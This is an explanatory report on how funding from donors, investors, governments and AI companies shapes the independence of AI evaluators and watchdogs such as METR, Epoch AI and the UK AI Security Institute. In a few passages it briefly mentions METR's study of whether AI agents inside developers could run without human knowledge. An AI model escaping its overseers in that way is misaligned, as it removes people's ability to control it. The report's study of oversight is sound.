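# Funding and the independence of AI oversight organisations

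## What are AI oversight organisations, and what would make one independent?

An AI oversight organisation is a body outside an AI company that tests, audits or investigates the company's systems or conduct, or campaigns about them. These companies are mostly frontier developers, the few firms that build the most capable general-purpose models. Without outside checks, the public would have only those firms' word on how dangerous their products are. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties group, makes the usual case that, compared with purely internal review, outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. It can reduce conflicts of interest only if the outsiders have none of their own, but their funding comes mostly from a few philanthropic donors, governments,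 and the AI companies and their staff.

### The kinds of body

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and studies whether developers could lose control of them. AI agents are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Donations fund METR, and it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models.

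Apollo Research tests models too, but as a firm. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) lists it among the businesses that have grown around the British government's AI testing. New laws should bring such firms more customers. In September 2026 California's governor signed two bills. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), they create a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), the American legal name for bodies that assess AI systems. Illinois went further and now requires frontier developers to have an outside audit every year.

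Governments run their own evaluators. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, which tests new models before companies release them. Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget.

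Campaign groups and research watchdogs read what companies publish, press legislators and try to get public attention, but mostly do no testing. Staff of the Transparency Coalition, for example, offered wording for the Illinois bill and testified at hearings on the Californian ones. Its *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* is both a useful summary of those laws and a participant's account of them.

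### Who needs permission

Almost none of these bodies can make a company do anything. Early on, when people had begun to describe METR as an auditor, it said publicly that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything, and that its work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude amounted to informal pilots or research collaborations. A non-disclosure agreement covered all of this work, so the evaluators had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what they had found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect the decision to release. The evaluators, who then belonged to the Alignment Research Center, also had poor access to GPT-4. They could not fine-tune the model (train it further on a particular task, which can bring out abilities that ordinary use misses), and they never had the version that OpenAI released.

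Being a government body does not give the British institute a firmer legal position. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), Members of Parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that the institute "is not a regulator" and listed its lack of statutory power over model access among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. That autumn, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, and it had no legal means of getting it back sooner.

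The European Union's AI Office is the main exception. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 92* of the AI Act, the Office may evaluate general-purpose models itself, appoint independent experts to do it, and request access, including to source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a company that refuses faces fines, but that the Office may evaluate a model only when the information it already has is insufficient or its scientific panel raises an alert. These powers are new. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began.

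The Illinois audit requirement also has legal force, but it requires the developer to undergo an audit. It does not give any particular auditor the power to inspect a developer uninvited.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants have debated independence for much longer than AI evaluators have, and their terms are useful here. *Exploring The IESBA Code*, a guide to the profession's ethics code from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), describes two requirements for auditors. They must keep a state of mind free from influence, and they must also appear independent to a "reasonable and informed third party".

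An AI oversight organisation is independent in fact if its choices and findings would be the same whoever paid it. It is independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew all its ties would still trust its findings. An organisation can have either kind of independence without the other. Outsiders may distrust an evaluator on a company's payroll even if it reports exactly what it would have reported anyway. They may also trust an evaluator with no financial conflicts that has held back a damaging result because a director dreads an awkward phone call. Nobody can directly observe what the same people would have written under another payer, so rules about independence mostly regulate appearance, which depends on visible ties.

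The accountants' guide lists five threats: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. Some of these can arise without any payment. Self-review, for example, is the danger that people will judge their own work too favourably. METR prototyped the approach behind the safety policies that many developers have since adopted, so it would face this threat if it assessed one of those policies, even unpaid.

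### What money can change

Money can affect an oversight organisation's capacity, agenda and findings, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them. Capacity is what the organisation is able to do, such as employ engineers, buy computing and survive the year. Its agenda is what it chooses to examine, and its findings are what it concludes.

Funding can affect an oversight organisation's capacity, findings and agenda. It is supposed to affect capacity, and hiring a better engineer with a grant does not compromise an organisation. A funder who changes the findings corrupts the work. Influence over the agenda is harder to judge. For example, a foundation concerned about engineered pandemics will fund tests of whether models help to make them, and those tests may be honest, while nobody funds tests of whether a hiring model discriminates. Every published finding could then be true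 while the overall picture is lopsided, and an outsider who checked only for distorted results would miss the problem.

### How money acts when nobody gives an order

Few funders send instructions, and they seldom need to. For example, a small evaluator might depend on one foundation's grants, even though the foundation's grants officer would never tell it what to write.

A grant officer influences the field first by choosing whom to fund. If forty groups apply and four get money, the officer has already decided much of what the field will study, without changing anyone's mind. Applicants know this, and some will write the proposal they think the officer wants to read. The terms of the grant also matter. A grant for a named project pays for little else, whereas general operating support can be spent on anything within the recipient's mission, which lets the recipient set its own agenda. Terms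 can also restrict publication. METR's early non-disclosure agreements did this, although they were attached to model access rather than funding.

Once an evaluator has a grant, it has to think about renewal. It has salaries to pay and funding that ends in a year, and its director can guess which findings would make the next talks with the funder unpleasant. The director may soften a sentence or pick a different question without the grant officer ever knowing.

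Motives like this are rarely written down, so one admission from METR is valuable. In early 2026 its staff assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that the need for good working relationships with the companies affected the design of the exercise and some judgement calls. METR let any company leave silently before it had approved the use of its confidential information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company began and dropped out. Staff set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and they sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main question. METR stands by its conclusions, and the terms were better than before, since no company had the right to approve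 the final publication. Still, the episode closely fits the pattern of the anxious director, though METR's concern was losing access and no company money was involved.

People also move between the funders, the companies and the bodies that write about them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) advises California on how to implement its law on frontier developers. According to its author notes, two of the thirteen writers have since gone to Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety work, and a third to Anthropic, while a member of the advisory group is now at OpenAI. They moved after finishing their work on the report, and nothing suggests that they slanted it. More generally, though, someone who may later want a job at a foundation or company has a reason to stay on good terms with it now, and someone who has just left one brings along its sense of which problems matter.

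Sometimes a person holds both positions at once. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, objected that Matt Clifford meant to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what protections the government had put in place. The letter contains no evidence that ARIA has made a decision in Anthropic's favour, but its complaint is about independence in appearance and is hard to answer on that ground.

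The bluntest way to put pressure on an oversight organisation is to withdraw something it depends on. A funder that stops paying can end an organisation's work in a month, and its other grantees hear about it. The British institute lost access to new models for 17 days, which immediately reduced what it could do. The American centre faces a related pressure. Two former officials told Burke that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre had already lost a director, who was hired and fired within days in April, and it has since stopped publishing its reports. Critics fear that officials will mute its findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring it more money, and both could be right.

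### Resource dependence

Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) gave a general account of these pressures in *The External Control of Organizations*, which founded what is now resource dependence theory. The theory explains what organisations do by looking at who controls the things they need. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, trace its central idea to the sociologist Richard Emerson, who held that A has power over B, and so B depends on A, to the degree that A controls something B values and cannot get elsewhere. The relation can run both ways, as when General Motors needed car bodies from Fisher Body and Fisher needed General Motors as its main buyer. Managers who want more autonomy can find other suppliers, grow, form associations and alliances, put a representative of the powerful party on their own board (which gains support but gives up some sovereignty), or merge with it.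 The theory recommends the least constraining tactic that works.

The "cannot get elsewhere" clause matters most for AI oversight. Ten donors who each give a tenth of an evaluator's funding have far less hold over it than one donor who gives everything. An evaluator can, with effort, replace a donor, but only OpenAI can give it access to OpenAI's unreleased models. By Emerson's definition, then, an evaluator that takes no company money may still depend heavily on the companies, while they depend on it only so far as they want its good opinion. An overseer can also try to reduce its dependence by lobbying for a legal right of access. This is a form of political action, which *Resource Dependence Theory* (2009), another review with the same title, includes among the options that Pfeffer and Salancik describe.

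The theory is more useful as a guide than as a proven law. Davis and Cobb note that its early support came from comparisons between whole industries, which may reveal little about single firms. One result was that competitors shared directors more often in certain kinds of industry. But American law had forbidden direct competitors to share directors since 1914, so the pattern most likely appeared because the industry categories were so broad that they grouped drug makers with paint makers.

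### Selection or influence

Funders pick people they already agree with, so a foundation's money may not be the reason the groups it supports share its views. The figures can look almost the same whether the funding changed the groups' views or the groups already agreed with the foundation.

Suppose that fifty of a hundred groups believe AI poses a severe risk, fifty do not, and a foundation shares the first view. In one case, the foundation gives grants to ten believers, and nobody changes their mind. All ten grantees then agree with the foundation, compared with 40 of the other 90 groups (44%). In a second case, the foundation picks ten groups at random, five of each opinion, and the money converts the five doubters. All ten grantees again agree with the foundation, compared with 45 of the other 90 (50%). The two cases would be hard to tell apart from a survey taken after the grants, but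 a survey taken before them would show that five of the grantees in the second case used to disagree with the foundation.

When funders select organisations that already share their views, each grantee keeps its independence, but the field may still suffer. If those organisations get money year after year, they hire and publish while organisations that disagree close, and in time most of the experts a legislator could call will share the funders' views. The range of opinion then narrows even though no one has softened a finding.

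### How much different kinds of evidence can prove

The best evidence about influence is a randomised experiment, in which a lottery decides who gets the money or which funder is named as its source. A lottery rules out selection because its result doesn't depend on what a group already thought. Foundations seldom award grants by lottery, so experimenters usually have to randomise something smaller.

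The natural experiment comes next, in which an outside event, such as a change in the law or a donor's sudden financial ruin, shifts money or access for reasons unrelated to the recipient's views. The White House's request to the companies was somewhat like this, since it reportedly had nothing to do with what the British institute had found, but seventeen days was too short to learn much from it.

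Correlations come third. They compare funded with unfunded groups as they are, and the example of the hundred groups above shows how little such a comparison can settle. Correlations between whole fields or countries are weaker evidence still. Davis and Cobb give an example from the 2008 US presidential election, in which well over 90% of African-American voters supported Barack Obama, yet states with a larger black population were, if anything, slightly less likely to vote for him.

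A single case is the weakest evidence of how often something happens, but unlike a correlation, it can show that the thing does happen, and how. METR's disclosure about its pilot is a strong case because METR's staff had nothing obvious to gain by making it. This ranking of evidence does not include simulations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) models the AI evaluation business, including companies, evaluators, regulators and funders, and presents the results as hypotheses for others to test.

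However strong an experiment on accountants is, its relevance to AI oversight depends on whether the same pressure is at work. An auditor who fears losing a client is in much the same position as an evaluator who fears losing access to an AI company. The comparison is weaker for a campaign group, which has no client and can criticise a company that has never given it access.

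## Who pays for AI oversight today?

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing the tests run on it and its known risks. The card generally names any outside evaluators that ran some of the tests, but it doesn't say who funds them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traces every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the evaluator responsible, and then to that evaluator's funders.

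Of 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were the developers' own, which leaves about 166 by others, or a little over two per system card. So developers pay for most of the testing they publish, as an ordinary business expense. There are few outside evaluators, and the same ones appear in several developers' cards. Some had funding from a developer whose models they were helping to evaluate.

Outside evaluators get their money from a small, recurring set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and this funding is significantly more concentrated than chance alone would make it. Random allocation also produces uneven shares. If ten funders drew lots to decide who pays for each of ten projects, on average three or four would pay for nothing, and almost certainly at least one would pay for two or more. Researchers can simulate this lottery many times and check how often the result is as lopsided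 as the real pattern. If it hardly ever is, luck is a poor explanation. But funders differ hugely in wealth and in how much they care about AI, so their money was never likely to be spread randomly, and the comparison doesn't show whether the concentration does any harm.

The researchers acknowledge that they could see only what evaluators and funders disclose. The missing information could bias the result either way. The true funding is less concentrated than it looks if evaluators name their big donors and leave out the small ones, and more concentrated if the big donors also give through intermediaries. System cards are also selective, because developers write them and decide which outside work to cite. An assessment that an evaluator publishes independently, as METR did with its risk report in 2026, may not appear in any card. Counting evaluations also gives a quick run of a standard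 test the same weight as a months-long investigation.

The study covers the field as a whole. Oversight bodies vary a good deal in how they are set up, and what a payer gets for its money depends on the set-up.

### Donations

Contributions made up 99.7% of the $13.6 million that METR took in during 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of the organisation's US tax filings. METR earned nothing from selling services. It spent $8.2 million, about half of it on salaries. These are the latest figures ProPublica gives, and they are too old to show METR's current size.

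Much of the money at that time came through the Audacious Project, a fundraising initiative hosted by the conference organiser TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced that the initiative had raised about $38 million for Canary, a project METR shares with the research organisation RAND, and that about $17 million of it would support work at METR. The $17 million is more than METR's entire income for the year, so part of it must belong to later years. Large grants make an evaluator's income vary sharply from year to year, so a single year's accounts can overstate or understate its usual funding.

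METR's named supporters now include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK's AI Security Institute, itself an evaluator, also funds METR, and the European AI Office pays it under a small contract for technical help in assessing loss-of-control risks. METR refuses gifts even from the staff of frontier developers.

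Transluce is a nonprofit that evaluates models and builds tools for understanding how they behave. Its first tax filing, republished by the website Siviq, covers only 29 May to 31 December 2024, when it raised $6.9 million and spent $1.7 million. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* lists its 2025 revenue sources as percentages, without a total. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI personally gave 38% of that year's revenue, and the companies themselves gave nothing. Transluce allows itself to sell evaluations to developers if it discloses the sales, but it had not sold any by November 2026.

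Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, an opinion piece, calls philanthropic support for these assessments unpredictable and insufficient. Neither METR nor Transluce seemed short of money in its 2024 filing. METR ended the year with $5.4 million in net assets, enough for about eight months at its rate of spending, and Transluce had enough for nearly two years. But these are two of the best-known evaluators in the field, and their accounts can't show whether other groups looked for donors and failed to find them.

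### Donations and consultancy

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and tests models. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more but doesn't give a yearly total. The grants dated 2026 add up to about $26.7 million, nearly all of it from Coefficient Giving. That includes one general grant of $22.7 million in October. Epoch AI doesn't state how many years this grant covers, so $26.7 million is probably too high for a normal year.

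Epoch AI also does contract work, but gives no prices for it. Its list of collaborations and consultations includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the European AI Office, the British government and the investment firm Bridgewater. It aims to charge at least as much as commercial consultants so that its donors don't subsidise its clients. It looks for partners whose decisions will affect the course of AI, and wants full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

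Mixed funding can raise questions about independence. Epoch AI worked with OpenAI to create FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. In 2026 it did a data audit of FrontierMath with OpenAI, and that year it also used the test to evaluate a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Nothing suggests that the scores were wrong. Still, a Google engineer could reasonably ask what OpenAI had gained from helping to build the test, and this doubt about the appearance of independence would not arise if donors had paid for all of it.

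Epoch AI has another, less direct tie to the industry because it keeps part of its diversified portfolio in semiconductor and AI stocks. It expects these shares to do well in the futures where AI matters most and its work is most useful. This is a sensible hedge, but it also means Epoch AI gains a little when the companies it studies do well. Transluce, by contrast, holds no shares in developers.

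### Clients and investors

In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. It argued that demand for its research and evaluations was growing fast and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. A group of investors led by the venture capital firm 50Y invested in building a product business, while philanthropy still funds part of the research and governance work. Apollo Research gave no figure for the investment or for what clients pay it.

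Apollo Research's product Watcher lets security teams and engineers control the AI agents their organisations use, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). Sales to ordinary businesses could make Apollo Research less dependent on the few developers whose models it evaluates, but they could also create a new conflict of interest. If a developer bought Watcher and Apollo Research then assessed how well that developer monitored its agents, Apollo Research would be judging its own product, which accountants call a self-review threat.

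Apollo Research tries to protect its mission by reserving the third seat on its board, and later the sixth, for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and has a mandate to put the mission first. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The board currently has three seats, so the other two directors could outvote him unless his mandate includes some kind of veto.

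Irregular (2025) tests how well advanced models withstand realistic security threats. In September 2025 it announced $80 million in funding led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and said its annual revenue was already in the millions. It named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies it works with, so it seems to earn at least some of that revenue from the developers whose models it assesses.

Goodfire has raised the most money. Its field is interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, and only its work checking other companies' models counts as oversight. Goodfire announced a $150 million investment in early 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Anthropic had taken part in an earlier $50 million round, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Goodfire would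 therefore have a conflict of interest if it assessed a model from Anthropic, one of its shareholders, and one about as serious if it assessed a model from OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor.

Venture capitalists accept that most of their companies will fail because a few will grow enormously. A business that only inspected half a dozen developers could hardly grow that much, so the investors must be expecting these companies to do more than that. Apollo Research says it expects safety to become a large market and plans to adapt its tools for a broader set of customers. A venture-backed evaluator can afford engineers whom a nonprofit cannot, but it has a commercial reason to assign them to its product. This affects what it works on more than what it finds, and all three companies took the money too recently for anyone to know how it will turn out.

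### Taxes

Government evaluators don't depend on donors or clients, though a government can cut their budgets. Going by the Associated Press's figures for the American centre, the British institute gets roughly $80 million a year. If that is right, British taxpayers pay more for outside checks on AI than all the donors to METR, Transluce and Epoch AI combined, who give about $47 million even when Epoch AI's large October grant is counted as one year's income. Some of the British money goes to other evaluators, as METR's list of supporters shows.

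### Watchdogs of everyday harms

Some groups, such as the AI Now Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, are more concerned with discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of workers than with catastrophic risks. They get funding from a mix of foundations. The mapping study would mostly miss them because it starts from tests that developers cite in system cards, and these groups do little such testing. Their total income would also be a poor measure of spending on AI oversight. For example, AI is only part of the Center for Democracy and Technology's work on civil liberties. The table below therefore leaves these groups out.

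| Organisation | Legal form | Main sources of money | Latest figure | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | US nonprofit | Donations; a small European AI Office contract | $13.6m income in 2024 | ProPublica |
| Transluce | US nonprofit | Donations | $6.9m income in the last seven months of 2024 | Siviq |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | Donations; consultancy | No yearly total; $26.7m in grants dated 2026 | Epoch AI |
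| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Investors; clients; some philanthropy | No sums announced | Apollo Research |
| Irregular | Private company | Investors; clients | "Millions" in yearly revenue; $80m raised in 2025 | Irregular |
| Goodfire | Private company | Investors; customers | $150m raised in 2026 | Goodfire |
| AI Security Institute | UK government body | Taxes | Roughly $80m a year | Associated Press comparison |
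| US counterpart of the AI Security Institute | Part of the US Commerce Department | Taxes | $10m a year | Associated Press |

### Names without sums, and sums without names

The table mixes yearly incomes, which organisations hope will recur, with investment rounds, which are single payments that may have to last for years. METR's income also understates what its work costs, because developers give it free use of their models. This matters because computing in this field is expensive. Information technology, for example, took up 28% of Transluce's spending in its first seven months.

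A more serious problem for anyone judging independence is that it is often unclear how much each donor gives. METR names its donors but doesn't publish the amounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether its largest donor supplies a tenth of its income or half. Resource dependence theory implies that this would be one of the most useful things to know. American tax filings include amounts, but the public versions omit donors' names. Transluce's filing shows "restricted" in place of each large donor's name, address and contribution. Epoch AI is unusual in publishing donors, dates and amounts together.

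Even complete donor lists would not always identify the original giver. American charities must report how much of their income came from large private gifts, counting only the part of each donor's giving above 2% of the charity's total support. In Transluce's filing for 2024, the threshold was about $138,000 and the amount above it was $161,901, which is exactly what a single private gift of $300,000 would produce. The other $6.6 million must then have come in at least 48 smaller gifts or from governments and public charities, which are exempt from the threshold. Public charities are a much more likely source for a new organisation with seven employees. They include the sponsors of donor-advised funds, which are accounts that let a rich person give in the charity's name. If so, a full list of Transluce's donors for that year would consist largely of intermediaries.

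Research about oversight can also be funded through intermediaries. *Audit Cards* (2025), by Staufer, Yang and colleagues, discusses what evaluators should disclose about their work. It states that the MATS Program, which trains AI safety researchers, paid stipends to two of the paper's authors. MATS raises money from donors, so readers have to look up those donors to find the original source of the stipends.

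### Beside the developers' money

The figures in the table for METR, Transluce, Epoch AI and the two government evaluators add up to about $137 million. This total is rough because it mixes 2024 figures with 2026 ones, may count some money twice where one body pays another, and leaves out many smaller groups. Adding the latest investments in Irregular and Goodfire raises it to about $367 million, though much of that investment will go on products.

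By comparison, AI Funding (2026), a newsletter on investment deals, reported in August that Anthropic had raised $15 billion in one deal, about 110 times the smaller total and 41 times the larger one. Money raised is only a stand-in for money spent, since Anthropic may use it over several years and also spends what its customers pay. But other developers are raising money too. The same newsletter listed $5 billion for Safe Superintelligence, more than thirteen times the larger total.

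Checking something normally costs far less than making it, so a gap of this size doesn't prove that oversight is underfunded. A more informative comparison would be between outside evaluators' budgets and what developers spend on testing their own models. The mapping study offers only a hint of this, because its ratio of about two internal evaluations for each outside one compares the number of tests, not the money spent on them.

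A developer, or a few of its richer employees, could cheaply become an evaluator's most important funder. A thousandth of Anthropic's deal would be $15 million, more than METR's income in 2024, and the full sum was twelve times Goodfire's valuation. An evaluator that refuses money from developers and their staff, as METR does, gives up the funders who could most easily afford to support it.

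## How much does AI safety depend on a few donors?

An evaluator that turns down AI companies' money has to rely mainly on governments and philanthropists, and Coefficient Giving dominates the philanthropy. The organisation, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, finds projects and recommends them to wealthy donors for funding. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011.

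Funders record grants for outside checks on AI companies under "AI safety", which also covers research on making models safe, training courses and policy work. Nobody publishes a total for oversight alone, so this section uses the total for AI safety.

### The size of the pool

Manifund runs a website where anyone can read and fund grant proposals. Its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, estimates what thirteen funders gave in 2025 and will give in 2026. The shares in the last column come from adding up the bulletin's figures.

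| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | 2% |
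| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | 1% |
| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m | 2% |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m | |

On these estimates, Coefficient Giving's share of the money will fall from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, although its giving has more than doubled.

The Herfindahl index measures this kind of concentration by squaring each funder's share of the total and adding up the squares. Ten funders with a tenth each give 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, and a single funder gives 1. For the funders in the table, the index falls from about 0.54 in 2025 to 0.33 in 2026, the same as for three funders of equal size.

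That fall depends on some weak estimates. The OpenAI Foundation has not published a list of its AI safety grants. Without its $250 million, Coefficient's share of the 2026 total would be 62% and the index 0.42. Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target, and Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling that also covers other causes, such as animal welfare. Some money also appears twice because Coefficient supports other funders in the table.

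Coefficient Giving's own figures are firmer. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. Yet in March, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) had said that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, so even the people who run the largest funder could not predict its giving a few months ahead. Coefficient's public database also omits its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation, Resolution.

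Other counts give Coefficient a smaller share. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), a critical commentary on the field, puts it at 30 to 40% of all funding tracked since 2017. In 2025 Coefficient estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion a year, was about twenty times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies a field of $450–750 million, so Coefficient's $168 million would be 22–37% of the total. These lower shares probably use a wider definition that includes foundations with only a passing interest in AI. An evaluator that needs several million dollars a year would find it hard to raise the money from those foundations, so the table is a better guide to how much it depends on a few donors.

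### Several funds with the same donors

Counting funds overstates the number of donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has long been the best-known alternative to Coefficient. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and, like Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, has financed it since 2019. Part-time recommenders estimate how much good each applicant would do with more money, and the funder decides how closely to follow them. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) describes twelve recommenders working for one funder, Tallinn, in a round that would pay out about $35 million.

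In 2026 Moskovitz joined as a second funder. According to Manifund, the main round came to $63.1 million, of which Tallinn is paying $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29.0 million. The round is almost twice as large as the previous year's, but 46% of it now comes from Moskovitz, whose foundation also pays for most of Coefficient's grants. A group that Coefficient has rejected can still get a second opinion, because the recommenders are different people, but it has less protection than before if Moskovitz loses interest in the whole field.

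Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses a similar method, also lists Tallinn and Moskovitz among its first funders. Earlier, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund and another programme, Lightspeed Grants, ran rounds at the same time with different recommenders, Tallinn was the largest funder of both.

Astralis, which works mainly in Europe and Asia, has the opposite structure, in which one set of grantmakers distributes money pooled from more than a dozen donors. It says that no donor dominates, and it accepts nothing from the major AI companies or their employees.

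### New money from AI wealth

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could outspend all of these funders. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) valued that stake at roughly $130 billion. One per cent of it would be $1.3 billion, more than the table shows for Coefficient in 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for reducing the risks of AI. The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* noted that the foundation had set no timetable for this. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) promised at least $1 billion within a year across all its programmes. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants. By November, Manifund could find neither a list of recipients nor any way for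 an AI safety group to apply.

Anthropic's seven founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates from their reported shareholdings that this could reach $37.8 billion, but the founders have not named any recipients, and the amount will change with the company's value. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised $250 million worth of computing over five years for British research on the safety of AI agents, but this does not cover salaries.

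People who made their fortunes in older technology companies have so far given AI safety much less than they could. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, gave about $10 million to 27 academic projects in 2025. It held three more calls for proposals in 2026 but had announced no winners by November. Promised funding may also fail to arrive. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found little sign of the money, and the plan is no longer on the fund's website.

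### What concentration means for one organisation

Shares of the whole field don't show how much a single organisation depends on its largest donor. Epoch AI, for example, publicly lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026, worth $47.8 million in all. The other donations it lists with stated amounts add up to $2.2 million, so Coefficient accounts for just under 96% of the $50.1 million total.

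Squaring that share gives about 0.91. The next largest source is Tallinn, who gave $600,000 directly and whose fund gave $646,000. Counted as one source, these gifts make up 2.5% of the total and add only 0.0006 when squared. The remaining donors add even less, so the Herfindahl index stays at about 0.91. Counting Tallinn and the fund as two donors would make almost no difference. It would matter more for an organisation with five equal donors, whose index is 0.20 if they are all independent but 0.28 if two of them are the same person. Moskovitz may have paid for part of the fund's latest grant to Epoch AI, made in October 2026, after he joined.

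The calculation leaves out small gifts, consultancy income and one grant from Schmidt Sciences, because Epoch AI doesn't publish the amounts. They would have to total about $45.6 million for Coefficient's share to fall to half, which is hard to believe because Epoch AI says it relies primarily on donors. Without the very large grant of October 2026, Coefficient's share would still be 92%.

That $22.7 million grant seems to be one instalment of a larger one, although it looks like a one-off in Epoch AI's list. Coefficient describes a three-year renewal of $68 million, and the October entry is almost exactly a third of that. Epoch AI can therefore probably expect similar sums in 2027 and 2028, which would give it security but keep it dependent on one funder.

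An organisation can have many donors and still depend mostly on one. In 2025 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that also tests models, announced more than $30 million from what it called a diverse group of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five of them, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and a fund that the AI companies' industry body supports. According to a copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* (2026), Coefficient gave $28.7 million over three years. If the total was only slightly above $30 million, the other funders together gave about a twentieth of it.

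### When donors fail or leave

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid for the FTX Future Fund, which started making grants in early 2022 and quickly became one of the main supporters of AI safety. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the loss at roughly $32 million a year in AI safety grants, almost a fifth of what Coefficient committed in 2024.

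Grantees also had to worry about money they had already received, because the managers of a bankrupt company can try to recover payments it made before it failed. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed many projects of the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time), agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. FTX's new managers also went to court for records of $6.5 million in payments to the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group. When a donor fails, a grantee can therefore lose future funding and also have to repay money it has already spent on salaries.

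Good Ventures caused a smaller shock in 2024 when it stopped funding several kinds of work, though it was in no financial trouble. A recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund that year listed them as many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on questions such as whether digital minds can suffer, high-school outreach, and the "rationality community", a movement devoted to clear thinking, where much early AI safety work began. If Coefficient's staff judged a project in one of these areas to be outstanding, they had to find another donor to pay for it. Coefficient is the largest grantmaker in the field, but it depends on Good Ventures, which provided all but a little over $200 million of the about $1 billion that Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025.

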